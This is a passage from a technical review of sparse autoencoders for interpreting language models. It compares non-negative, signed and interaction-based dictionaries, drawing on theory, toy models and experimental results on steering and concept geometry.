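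Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 400 features in 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks used half a dimension per feature, storing features in pairs with exactly opposite directions. At other levels of sparsity, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. In some of these shapes the interference is slightly positive, and the networks learned a small negative bias that pushes it below zero, so ReLU removes it along with the negative interference.

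Atoms that point in opposite directions need not represent opposite concepts. Suppose a language model stored "Hebrew script" and "tax law" in opposite directions. A signed dictionary could cover both with a single latent, saving an atom, but the latent's positive and negative activations would represent unrelated concepts. A non-negative dictionary would use a separate latent for each concept.

The toy models are weaker evidence that real features are one-sided, because Elhage and colleagues drew all feature values in these experiments from between 0 and 1. They also found that features that never occur together tend to have negative interference. Real opposites such as hot and cold seldom describe the same thing, so they are also good candidates for opposite directions. Finding two opposite atoms in a dictionary therefore doesn't show whether they represent two ends of one concept or two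 unrelated concepts.

### A theory of atomic features

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, the researchers behind *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn the non-negative view into a theory with testable predictions. They postulate that a model's representation of every text is exactly a sum of atoms in non-negative amounts, with at most K atoms active at a time out of a much larger number M. The atoms must also satisfy a condition that keeps them distinguishable. For some fixed γ > 0, every list of coefficients v with at most 2K nonzero entries, of either sign, has to satisfy

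‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where the columns of A are the atoms. In words, no small group of atoms may come close to cancelling.

The first theorem concerns rival dictionaries that meet the same conditions and fit every text exactly. It assumes that every set of K features occurs together in some texts, in sufficiently varied amounts. No rival can then fit every text with fewer than K active atoms per text, and a rival with the same number of atoms and the same K must be the original dictionary in a different order. A rival with fewer atoms in total needs at least 2K active atoms for some texts.

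The proof makes little use of the sign rule. When K = 2, the texts that use atoms a₁ and a₂ spread over part of a plane. A rival dictionary describes each of these texts with a pair of its own atoms, and it has only finitely many pairs. A pair that spans a different plane can cover at most a line of this one, and finitely many lines can't cover all the texts, so some rival pair must span the same plane. The same holds for the plane of a₁ and a₃. The two planes meet in the line through a₁, so one of the rival atoms must lie on that line.

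The proof so far has not used the signs of the coefficients, so the rival atom could still be a₁ or −a₁. Non-negativity is used only here, to exclude −a₁, which would need a negative coefficient. With signed features, the same argument would make the dictionary unique up to flipping the direction of atoms. The part of the proof about smaller dictionaries also uses only spans and the number of active atoms. Donoho and Stodden needed non-negative data to determine the parts of an image, but this theorem relies almost entirely on sparsity.

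An informal example in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", but to describe a lone tree they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk". The plain word "tree" is favored because it describes the lone tree with one term instead of two. Allowing subtraction doesn't change this, because "sidewalktree minus sidewalk" also has two terms.

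The condition on cancelling forbids a dictionary from containing both a and −a, because equal amounts of the two sum to zero. The theory therefore excludes sign splitting and the opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models. It also excludes any concept with two ends, measured from its midpoint, because the non-negativity rule forbids the negative amount and the cancelling condition forbids the second atom. The storage argument and the atomic theory both support non-negative features, but they describe incompatible arrangements.

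A second theorem makes the theory testable by covering dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom and that fit the data only approximately. If such a dictionary fits about as well as its size allows, and each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others, then the dictionary must contain close matches for the most common atoms. Non-negativity again fixes the direction of each learned atom. It also lets the proof treat a latent as active when its coefficient exceeds a positive threshold, though a proof for signed codes could use a threshold on the coefficient's absolute value instead.

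Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million embedded texts. Two atoms counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

- Of the atoms in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary.
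- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. Principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%.
- The larger dictionaries recovered broad and narrow features together, such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane".

These results support the idea that sparse dictionaries find something stable, which earlier work had given reasons to doubt, but they are much weaker evidence about sign. Principal components allow negative amounts, but they also have to be at right angles and are not sparse, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. A signed sparse autoencoder trained on the same texts would be a more informative comparison, but Peng and colleagues did not include one. They name the residual stream, where most work on language models takes its activation vectors, as a next place to test the theory.

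### Concepts that an encoder cannot isolate

Even if stable atoms exist, an autoencoder may miss some of them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the nonlinearity as a projection, which moves the list of scores to the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, this set is the non-negative orthant. For TopK, it is the set of points in that orthant with at most k nonzero entries. The permitted set and the linear scores together determine where in activation space each latent is active.

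A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts form clusters at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a line. A latent active above 1.5 isolates the last cluster, and one active below 0.5 isolates the first, but no single latent is active only for the middle cluster. With TopK, a latent is active only if its score is among the k highest, so the region where it is active also depends on the other latents' scores and consists of wedges. TopK can therefore isolate some clusters that lie between others, as long as the clusters differ in angle. But it uses the same k for every input, although some concepts vary in one dimension and others in many.

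*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur et al., 2025) summarizes tests on artificial clusters in which the failures matched these predictions. ReLU and JumpReLU latents were poor at picking out clusters that a flat boundary cannot separate, and TopK had large errors on clusters that vary in more than k dimensions. Similar problems appeared in a small language model trained on formal languages and in DINOv2, an image model.

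They also built SpaDE, an autoencoder whose latents respond to the distance between an activation vector and a learned prototype, and it isolated both kinds of cluster. SpaDE's coefficients are non-negative and sum to one, so the sign rule can't be why the other designs did worse. Allowing negative activations wouldn't help in the example with three clusters either, because a signed latent with a threshold is active for the two outer clusters but not the middle one. If no latent matches a concept, the encoder may have missed it even though the model represents it, whatever signs the encoder allows.

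### Why broad features disappear

Larger dictionaries often lose broad features, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, but a larger dictionary instead had separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64 and so on. In the related case of *feature absorption*, the broad latent remains but is inactive on some inputs that fit it. For example, a latent for words that start with S may be active on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent.

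Training favors this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let "dog" and "labrador" be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose a text about a labrador is represented by their sum. Two latents, one per direction, need coefficients that sum to 2 to reconstruct this vector. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions needs a coefficient of only √2, about 1.41. The merged latent therefore incurs a smaller penalty, whether the penalty is on the sum of the coefficients or the number of active latents, and the "dog" latent can then be inactive for labradors. The reduction would be the same if negative coefficients were allowed.

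Dorrell generalizes this to a condition that every pair of features in an optimal non-negative dictionary must meet. The condition uses the second feature's coefficient, with its mean subtracted and then scaled so that its lowest value is −1. If θ is the angle between the two atoms, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values that this rescaled coefficient takes on inputs where the first feature is inactive. With more than two features, the condition applies to all the angles at once, and the interval becomes a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the observed points.

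Two rare and independent features satisfy the condition at any angle, because the second still covers its full range when the first is inactive. "Dog" and "labrador" do not, because "labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is. The only value in the collection is then −1, so the condition requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a broad feature and a narrow one that occurs only within it. The missing "dog" latent results from the training objective and isn't evidence that the network lacks the broader concept.

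Dorrell checked the condition on a public autoencoder for the small language model GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same autoencoder processed French and German Wikipedia or computer code. Many were hierarchies that the training data had not contained. For example, a latent for French loan words was active on so much of the French text that some grammatical latents were never active without it.

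This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, who found broad and narrow features side by side. The two accounts assume different costs. Dorrell's objective charges for every unit of every coefficient, so merging always saves something. In the atomic theory, up to K active atoms are free, so a dictionary with enough room gains nothing by merging. Peng and colleagues tracked this for texts beginning with the letter a, sorted by their first two letters:

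| Latents in dictionary | Share of "ah" texts | Share of "ab", "ap" and "as" texts |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 88–99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24–39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 93–98% |

Each share is the fraction of texts on which the best "a" latent was active. The broad feature nearly vanished at the middle dictionary size and then returned. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest one, the dip disappeared. Both accounts therefore attribute splitting to pressure for sparsity. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) points out that training does not necessarily reach the optimum such theories describe, so it is less certain how well they apply to trained autoencoders.

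Dorrell also works out when a non-negative dictionary needs a pair of opposite atoms, and here the sign rule does matter. For a quantity that varies along a single line, the optimal bias is the median of the data if the reconstruction is nearly perfect. When more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, that value is the median, all other values lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are data on both sides of the median, and the optimal dictionary has exactly two latents with opposite atoms. A mention of tennis needs only one latent, because most texts don't mention it. Formality may well need two, since most texts are somewhat above or below the middle.

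*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds such pairs in language models, among the most frequently active latents of TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 and of a JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2. According to Dorrell, these latents are active on 10% to 50% of inputs, and the pairs disappear when the autoencoder may use negative coefficients. This is expected if each pair represents one quantity with two directions. Two unrelated concepts this common could hardly share a line, because they would occur together too often. Rare pairs could still be unrelated concepts sharing a line, as in the toy models.

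Splitting and absorption also weaken the first argument for the rule, that zero means absence. In a dictionary with absorption, the "dog" latent is zero for a text about a labrador, and another latent carries the information about dogs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), warns against equating an inactive latent with absent information. *Beyond a Bag of Features* finds a related mismatch in controlled edits to the meaning of texts, where the change in the set of active latents did not track the size of the change a person would see. A concept may well be one-sided, either present or absent as the theory holds, even though its latent is zero for some texts that contain it.

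## The view that many concepts are axes with two ends

A film review can be positive, negative or neutral, and the pressure in a pipe can be too high, too low or normal. Such properties vary in two directions from a middle, so they don't fit the picture of a concept that is either absent or present to some degree. If a network stores sentiment along one direction d, a signed code needs only one coefficient, such as 2 for an enthusiastic review, 0 for a neutral one and −2 for a hostile one. A non-negative dictionary has to use sign splitting, with atoms d and −d, or it can represent only one end of the concept. Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts in language models have two ends, including male and female and positive and negative sentiment. Both their group and Wieciech and colleagues built autoencoders with signed coefficients, so that one latent can represent both ends.

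Wieciech and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data. They generated vectors in 512 dimensions from 128 random directions, each active in 5% of the vectors. An active direction had a positive amount 70% of the time and a negative amount otherwise. Three of the autoencoders that they trained on these vectors gave these results:

| Autoencoder | Latents | Squared error | Active latents | Positive side | Negative side |
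|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | 128 | 0.0130 | 9.4 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Non-negative | 256 | 0.0100 | 9.2 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed | 128 | 0.0100 | 9.2 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The last two columns give the factor, ideally 1, that best rescales the recovered amounts to the true ones. With 128 latents, the non-negative autoencoder mostly kept the more common positive end and lost the negative one. With 256, it matched the signed autoencoder in error and number of active latents. Sign splitting therefore doesn't worsen reconstruction or sparsity if the dictionary has room for both atoms. The remaining dispute is over the extra width, the two names for one concept, and whether people can control the concept as well through two latents as through one.

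### Word analogies and differences between means

Zhu and colleagues draw support from two older methods that use subtraction. The first is the word analogy. In models that give each word a vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" acts as a direction for gender, and the reverse step undoes it.

The other is difference-in-means, which makes a steering vector from the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts. Adding the vector moves the model toward one set, and subtracting it moves the model toward the other. Earlier studies found that this simple method often steers models better than sparse autoencoders. Zhu and colleagues suspect that one reason is that sparse autoencoders don't allow negative coefficients.

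However, both methods would also work if concepts had only one end. To motivate their design, Zhu and colleagues describe "man" as roughly "people" plus "male", and "woman" as "people" plus "female". Suppose "male" and "female" are two separate atoms, each present or absent, and "king" is "people" plus "royal" plus "male". Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" then gives exactly "people" plus "royal" plus "female", which is "queen", whatever the angle between "male" and "female".

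Difference-in-means gives a signed vector even for a concept with one end, because swapping the two groups reverses the difference. Suppose texts about tennis have an amount of 4 along some atom and all other texts have 0. The difference is 4 times the atom, and subtracting it from a text about cooking gives an amount of −4, which no real text has. The method also doesn't determine a zero point. The midpoint between the two averages would be a sensible neutral point for sentiment, but for tennis it is 2, which has no special meaning.

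### Keeping the largest coefficients, whatever their sign

Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK autoencoder changes one step of TopK by keeping the k scores with the largest absolute values, with their signs, and setting the others to zero. Zhu and colleagues show that in one trained autoencoder of this kind, latent 15741 is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in pairs of sentences that are otherwise the same.

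They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Each dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the activation vector had dimensions, and k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error for most sparsity levels.

Zhu and colleagues count seven probing and steering tasks, six from the public benchmark SAEBench. Across those six, at two layers of each model, AbsTopK scored highest in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven. On Qwen3-4B at layer 20, for instance, it was the worst of the three methods at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can classify texts. The slides for the 2026 conference version describe the results as "best or near-best", which fits these numbers better than the original claim that AbsTopK wins across the whole suite.

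AbsTopK scored highest in every comparison on two tasks that measure how cleanly a concept can be removed. In one, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using data in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. Researchers then set selected latents to zero to make the classifier ignore gender, and the score is the share of the possible improvement achieved. On Qwen3-4B at layer 18, AbsTopK scored 0.35 and TopK 0.26. Part of this lead may come from the design, because setting one signed latent to zero removes both ends of an axis, while an axis split across two latents requires changing both. Wieciech and colleagues avoided both tasks because a 2026 audit had questioned how reliable they are.

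Zhu and colleagues also steered the two larger models toward safer behaviour. They measured the effect with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score means safer responses, and the side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell gives the HarmBench score, then the MMLU score:

| Model and layer | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
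|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma2-2B, 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat the non-negative autoencoders on both tests in every row, but difference-in-means beat AbsTopK on HarmBench in three rows of four. All the methods raised safety by at least 50 points, while AbsTopK and TopK differed by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Zhu and colleagues do not report the spread over training runs, so it is unclear how much of this difference is chance. According to an online summary, the 2026 conference version keeps the same figures for Qwen3-4B at layer 18 and adds two larger models. On one of these,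 Llama-3.1-8B, difference-in-means again led on HarmBench, with 92.4 against 91.3 for AbsTopK and 89.2 for TopK.

These experiments support signed coefficients as an engineering choice but are weaker evidence that concepts have two ends. Each AbsTopK atom covers two directions, so at equal width AbsTopK can use twice as many directions as TopK. A fairer comparison would use a TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents, which Zhu and colleagues did not train.

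The sign rule also allows steering in both directions, because it restricts only the coefficients that the encoder produces. Someone who steers can multiply an atom by any number. Zhu and colleagues describe setting a latent of an ordinary autoencoder to a negative value to suppress its concept. If AbsTopK gives better control, it is probably because training on both ends of a line produces a better-placed atom.

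### How much width a signed dictionary saves

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE of Wieciech and colleagues addresses width more directly by giving each latent one atom and a gate for each sign. The encoder subtracts the bias from the activation vector and projects the result onto the atom. The latent's coefficient is positive if the projection is above a positive threshold, negative if it is below a negative threshold, and zero otherwise. The thresholds only determine whether a latent is active, so they don't shrink its coefficient as a shifted ReLU would. The number of active latents can also vary between inputs, unlike in AbsTopK.

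Suppose a non-negative dictionary has H latents, one for each feature, and a fraction p of the features belong to exactly opposite pairs. A signed dictionary needs one latent for each pair and one for each remaining feature, which makes

H(1 − p) + Hp/2 = H(1 − p/2)

latents. If H is 16,384 and a quarter of the features belong to pairs, those 4,096 features need 2,048 latents and the other 12,288 need one each. The total is 14,336, a saving of an eighth. Halving the dictionary without loss would require every feature to have an opposite.

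A signed dictionary saves some memory even when p is small. In the models that Wieciech and colleagues studied, an atom has 2,048 numbers, and a signed latent needs three more for its thresholds and scale. By their count, the signed dictionary is smaller overall once p exceeds 6/2051, or about 0.3%.

Nobody knows the true p, so they compared dictionaries on two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They took activations from three places in a middle layer: the MLP output, the attention output (attention moves information between tokens), and the residual stream. With about 64 active latents per token, a signed dictionary of 16,384 latents reconstructed the activations about as well as a non-negative one of 32,768. The difference in the share of variance explained ranged from −0.008 to +0.022.

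This result looks like the saving for p = 1, but it can't show that each signed latent represents what would otherwise take two latents, because much of the larger dictionary went unused. At the MLP output of Pythia-1B, about 74% of the larger dictionary's latents were never active, which leaves about 8,600 in use. Nearly all of the signed latents were active at least sometimes, so the signed dictionary had almost twice as many latents in use at half the nominal size. The result does show that this way of training keeps more of the dictionary in use, a practical advantage whether or not concepts have two ends.

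When both dictionaries had 16,384 latents, the signed one explained 0.013 to 0.017 more of the variance at the two MLP outputs. It roughly tied at the residual stream of Pythia-1B and did slightly worse in the other three places. Wieciech and colleagues also counted the signed latents with substantial activity on both sides, and their share ranged from 4% to 77% depending on the model and the place. They warn that this count measures how the dictionary uses its capacity and does not estimate p, since a latent's two signs may represent unrelated things.

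### Opposite pairs in ordinary autoencoders

Frequently active latents in ordinary sparse autoencoders are more direct evidence for two-ended quantities, because those autoencoders weren't designed to find such quantities. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* measures how close each latent comes to having an exact opposite. For each pair of latents, it multiplies the cosine similarity between their encoder directions by the cosine similarity between their atoms. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent. Exact opposites score 1, because both similarities are −1. Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Nearly identical latents would also score high, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had already reported that these latents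 usually come in nearly opposite pairs and that they align with the directions along which the residual stream varies most.

The later study tested whether dense latents are an artefact of training by removing the subspace they span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and then training a new autoencoder. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, but one trained after removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did learn them. The dense signals therefore come from the language model, and the sign rule splits them into pairs, as the previous section explained. The optimal pair divides its line at the median, so each latent is active on at most half of the inputs. Dorrell notes that this matches the study's finding that no dense latent exceeds that limit.

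Some of these signals are quantities that vary in two directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the combined activation of one opposite pair closely follows the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when probability is spread over many possible next tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. Other dense latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Treating the entropy pair as two separate concepts would obscure the single quantity they track together. But dense latents are a small part of a dictionary, and many of them represent information the model uses for its own processing, so they provide little evidence about concepts such as gender or sentiment.

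### Two meanings on one line

A signed latent can also join two unrelated concepts, as in the earlier example of "Hebrew script" and "tax law". Their directions don't have to be exactly opposite. Wieciech and colleagues consider two features that never occur together and whose directions have cosine similarity c ≤ 0. A single signed atom representing both loses at least a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This minimum loss is zero for exact opposites and half for directions at right angles. Training therefore favours opposed directions, regardless of what the features mean.

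Wieciech and colleagues used a blinded audit to measure how often this happens. They sampled 150 latents that were active on both sides and showed two language models 12 text excerpts for each side, without indicating the sign. The models described each set of excerpts, then classified the two sets as opposites, related in some other way, or unrelated.

Of the 135 latents on which the judges agreed, only 2 (1.5%) had two sides that were clear opposites. One separated concrete plural nouns from abstract ones. The judges found the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for random pairings of sides from different latents (65%). The share was similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and for nearly opposite pairs of latents in a non-negative autoencoder (63%).

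The judges could recognize clear opposites, since they identified all four examples that the researchers had mixed in. But both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides of only 36% of the latents, so they may have missed some real oppositions.

The conference version of AbsTopK gives a much higher figure. According to the same online summary, a language model judged about 20% of AbsTopK latents in Gemma2-2B to have opposite meanings on their two sides, compared with about 2% for TopK. The TopK figure is a weak baseline because TopK latents never have negative activations. The blinded audit deserves more weight because it had two judges and compared its latents with random pairings. But it included only 30 AbsTopK latents, from other models and with fewer latents active at a time. The true share for AbsTopK on Gemma2-2B could therefore be well above 1.5%, though even 20% would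 be a minority of signed latents.

### What would show that an axis is one concept

If a direction represents one concept with two ends, pushing the model in opposite directions along it should have opposite effects. Wieciech and colleagues tested this on 146 latents from their audit. They set each latent to several positive and negative values, recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed, and compared the changes at the two extremes. Their score is 1 if the changes are exact opposites and negative if both pushes change the predictions in similar ways. The signed latents averaged 0.83. Pushes of the same size along random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because moving either way mainly disturbed the model.

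Pushing the model in opposite directions along these axes has opposite effects, yet the judges found the two sides of most of the same latents unrelated. Mirrored effects are therefore not enough to show that an axis is one concept. If two unrelated concepts such as "Hebrew script" and "tax law" shared an axis, pushing toward one would also push away from the other, and the effects could mirror each other closely.

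Wieciech and colleagues also pushed along pairs of nearly opposite latents in a non-negative autoencoder, raising one latent and then the other. These pairs scored between −0.38 and −0.71, and they concluded that such a pair doesn't form one axis. The scores are little evidence about sign splitting itself, because adding an atom is exactly the same edit as subtracting its opposite. If a signed latent's line were truly split into two opposite latents, the pair would score the same as the signed latent. The pairs in this comparison must therefore have differed from the signed latents in direction or in the size of the push.

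A stronger test would require the effects in each direction to match the meaning of that end across many contexts. Some dense pairs fail it. In one passage, a pair in Gemma 2 2B distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering toward either end moved the model's continuations toward that end's topic in the given passage. The pair therefore gives two-way control, but its ends have no fixed meaning that a label could capture. A judge found 4% of the continuations unclear when comparing them with examples from the same passage, and 71% unclear when comparing them with examples from other passages.

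The middle also needs testing, because two separate concepts can look like an axis if a researcher examines only the extremes. The sentence pairs for "man" and "woman" show what latent 15741 does at its ends. If the latent represents gender as one axis, words such as "person" should fall between "man" and "woman", near the neutral point, and moving an activation to that point should make the model's continuations neutral too. Mixed reviews are an especially informative test for sentiment. If praise and criticism are two ends of one axis, a review with equal amounts of both should land near zero, like a review with no opinion. If they are separate parts, both should be present at once, and the mixed review should look quite different from the neutral one.

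A latent's zero is not necessarily the neutral point of its concept. A penalty on the size of a signed code's coefficients is smallest when zero lies at the median of the data. If most reviews in the training data are favourable, the median review is mildly positive, and a truly neutral one gets a negative coefficient. A researcher who reads the sign as the end of the axis would mistake neutral reviews for unfavourable ones. Locating the neutral point requires texts that people have independently judged to be neutral. Wieciech and colleagues found that the effects of their latents changed steadily across seven values from strongly negative to strongly positive. This shows that the control is graded, but doesn't establish that any value in between is neutral.

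## The view that concepts interact and do not simply sum

Signed and non-negative dictionaries allow features to take different ranges of values, but both rebuild an activation vector as a sum in which an atom contributes the same thing whatever else is active. On the third view, this assumption is wrong because concepts change what other concepts contribute. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, gives the example of "surprise", which leads to joy when combined with "birthday" and to anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Negation may be another example, since "not" affects each word it modifies differently.

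Examples like these don't prove by themselves that concepts interact. "Birthday" may produce the joy and "diagnosis" the anxiety without any contribution from "surprise". We can't tell whether the concepts interact without knowing what each one does alone.

### Measuring an interaction

Let f be some measured effect, such as how strongly a model favours a certain next word. Write f(a,b) for its value when concepts a and b are both present, and put 0 in place of a concept that is absent. The interaction is

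f(a,b) − f(a,0) − f(0,b) + f(0,0)

| | Neither | a alone | b alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive pair | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Gated pair | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

In the gated pair, a adds 2 on its own but 6 when b is present. If the effect is a sum of separate parts, g(a) + h(b), the terms in the formula cancel and the interaction is zero, whether the parts are positive or negative. Signed coefficients therefore can't produce the interaction of 4 in the second row. The choice of zero point doesn't matter either, because adding the same number to all four measurements leaves the interaction unchanged.

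The measurement scale affects the measured interaction. Suppose a judge rates texts from 0 to 100, and the rating is 10 with neither concept and 70 with either one alone. If their effects added, the rating with both would be 130, but the scale stops at 100, so the formula gives an interaction of −30 or less even if nothing in the model interacts.

### Products in the decoder

PolySAE, the autoencoder of Koromilas and colleagues with product terms in its decoder, keeps the ordinary linear encoder, so a person can still study its latents one at a time. In full, it rebuilds an activation vector as

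x ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖqᵢⱼₖ

Each p is a vector for a pair of latents, and each q is a vector for a triple. Training also sets the weights λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, the decoder is an ordinary one.

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and in GPT-2 Small each would need a vector of 768 numbers, which is too much to store. PolySAE instead compresses the whole code into 64 numbers, squares each one, and gives each square a single vector. Squaring a sum of coefficients produces their pairwise products. If one of the 64 numbers is z₁ + z₂, its square is 4 when both coefficients are 1, and 1 when one is 1 and the other is 0, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Cubes do the same for triples. These additions enlarge the autoencoder for GPT-2 Small by less than 3%. However, all the pair vectors lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, so one pair's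 vector can't change independently of the rest.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary autoencoders on four language models and with three ways of selecting the active latents, always with 16,384 latents and 64 active. The main test was to classify texts, for example by language or topic, from a single latent. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. Averaged over the twelve settings it rose from 66.4 to 74.7. They also report how much each method gains when the classifier may use five latents, which gives these scores for the TopK versions:

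| Model | Ordinary, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | Ordinary, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

PolySAE seems to concentrate information about a topic in fewer latents. With five latents, its lead shrinks in most settings, and it falls behind on Gemma.

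It is less clear that the products are responsible. If activation vectors contained a lot that a sum misses, products should reduce the reconstruction error. They did so in only three of the twelve settings, and the error was higher in seven. The main ablations also keep the products throughout. In them, requiring the compression step's directions to be at right angles raised the score by 2.9 points. This requirement also shapes the ordinary atoms, so a decoder without products might benefit from it too.

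There is better evidence that the product terms capture something other than which latents appear together. The strength of a pair's product term hardly correlated with how often the two latents were active at once (0.06), whereas the covariance of latents in an ordinary autoencoder correlated strongly with co-occurrence (0.82). The strong pairs included "star" with "coffee" and "DNA" with "mod", as in "genetically modified".

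The steering experiment supports the view that concepts sum more than it seems to. For 27 combined concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added the atoms of the two parts to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the combined concept became more likely as the next word. Adding "Canada" and "oil" made the model output the name of the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's atoms worked better than those of an ordinary autoencoder for 21 of the 27 concepts. But Koromilas and colleagues added only the sum of the two atoms, without the pair's own vector, so GPT-2's later layers evidently turned that sum into the combined concept.

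Some researchers build multiplication into the language model itself. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so a unit that computes s·c responds only when both s and c are present. Koromilas and colleagues cite work showing that people can read such pairwise interactions directly from the layer's weights. Most language models use other nonlinear functions, so this approach requires building a model for the purpose. Bilinear autoencoders analyse existing models, but they multiply the raw numbers of the activation vector rather than the latents.

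### How much a plain sum leaves out

Claflin measured more directly what a sum of concepts misses. He trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the reconstruction error from the latents. One part of the second network takes a weighted sum of the latents, and the other multiplies them in pairs. Together they cut the error by 23.4%, compared with a reconstruction from the 250 strongest latents. The weighted sum supplied 95.5% of this correction and the products 4.5%, so a better sum could provide most of what the second network recovered.

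Claflin then trained all the parts together, which lowered the error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary autoencoder. The added parts make up about a third of the combined model, so a larger ordinary autoencoder might have closed some of the gap. Claflin stresses how much the products achieve with 3% of the parameters. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction shifts the language model's predictions. The products alone reduced this shift by 8.6%, but the added weighted sum alone reduced it by 50.9%. Both together reduced it by 51.9%, one percentage point more than the sum alone.

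The study also includes a factorial test, which is the right kind of test for an interaction. Claflin crossed formal and informal texts with emotional and neutral ones, found a feature of the product pathway that responded to these conditions, and held it at several values while measuring the logits of words such as "therefore" and "totally". Formality and emotion interacted (p = 0.027), a result that chance alone would produce in about one of 37 such tests. However, Claflin had picked the feature from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the same four conditions, and tested it in only one model. The result is therefore weak evidence that networks store interactions in general. The error figures in the same study are more reliable, and they favour the view that concepts sum.

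### Concepts that fill curves

A concept can also fail to fit the formula "amount times direction" even on its own. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations of Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* and found that the days of the week lie on a ring and colours on a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it. Ages, temperatures and years also form curves. Researchers call such shapes manifolds. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre of "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model uses these shapes.

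If the days of the week lie on a ring, no single direction corresponds to "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Seven steps also lead back to the start, which repeatedly adding the same direction can never do.

Bhalla and colleagues use a model in which each active concept contributes one point on its own curved shape, and these contributions add. They adopt this model to make the question precise and don't claim that networks work this way. The model drops the assumption that a concept is one direction but keeps additivity between concepts, so different concepts still don't interact.

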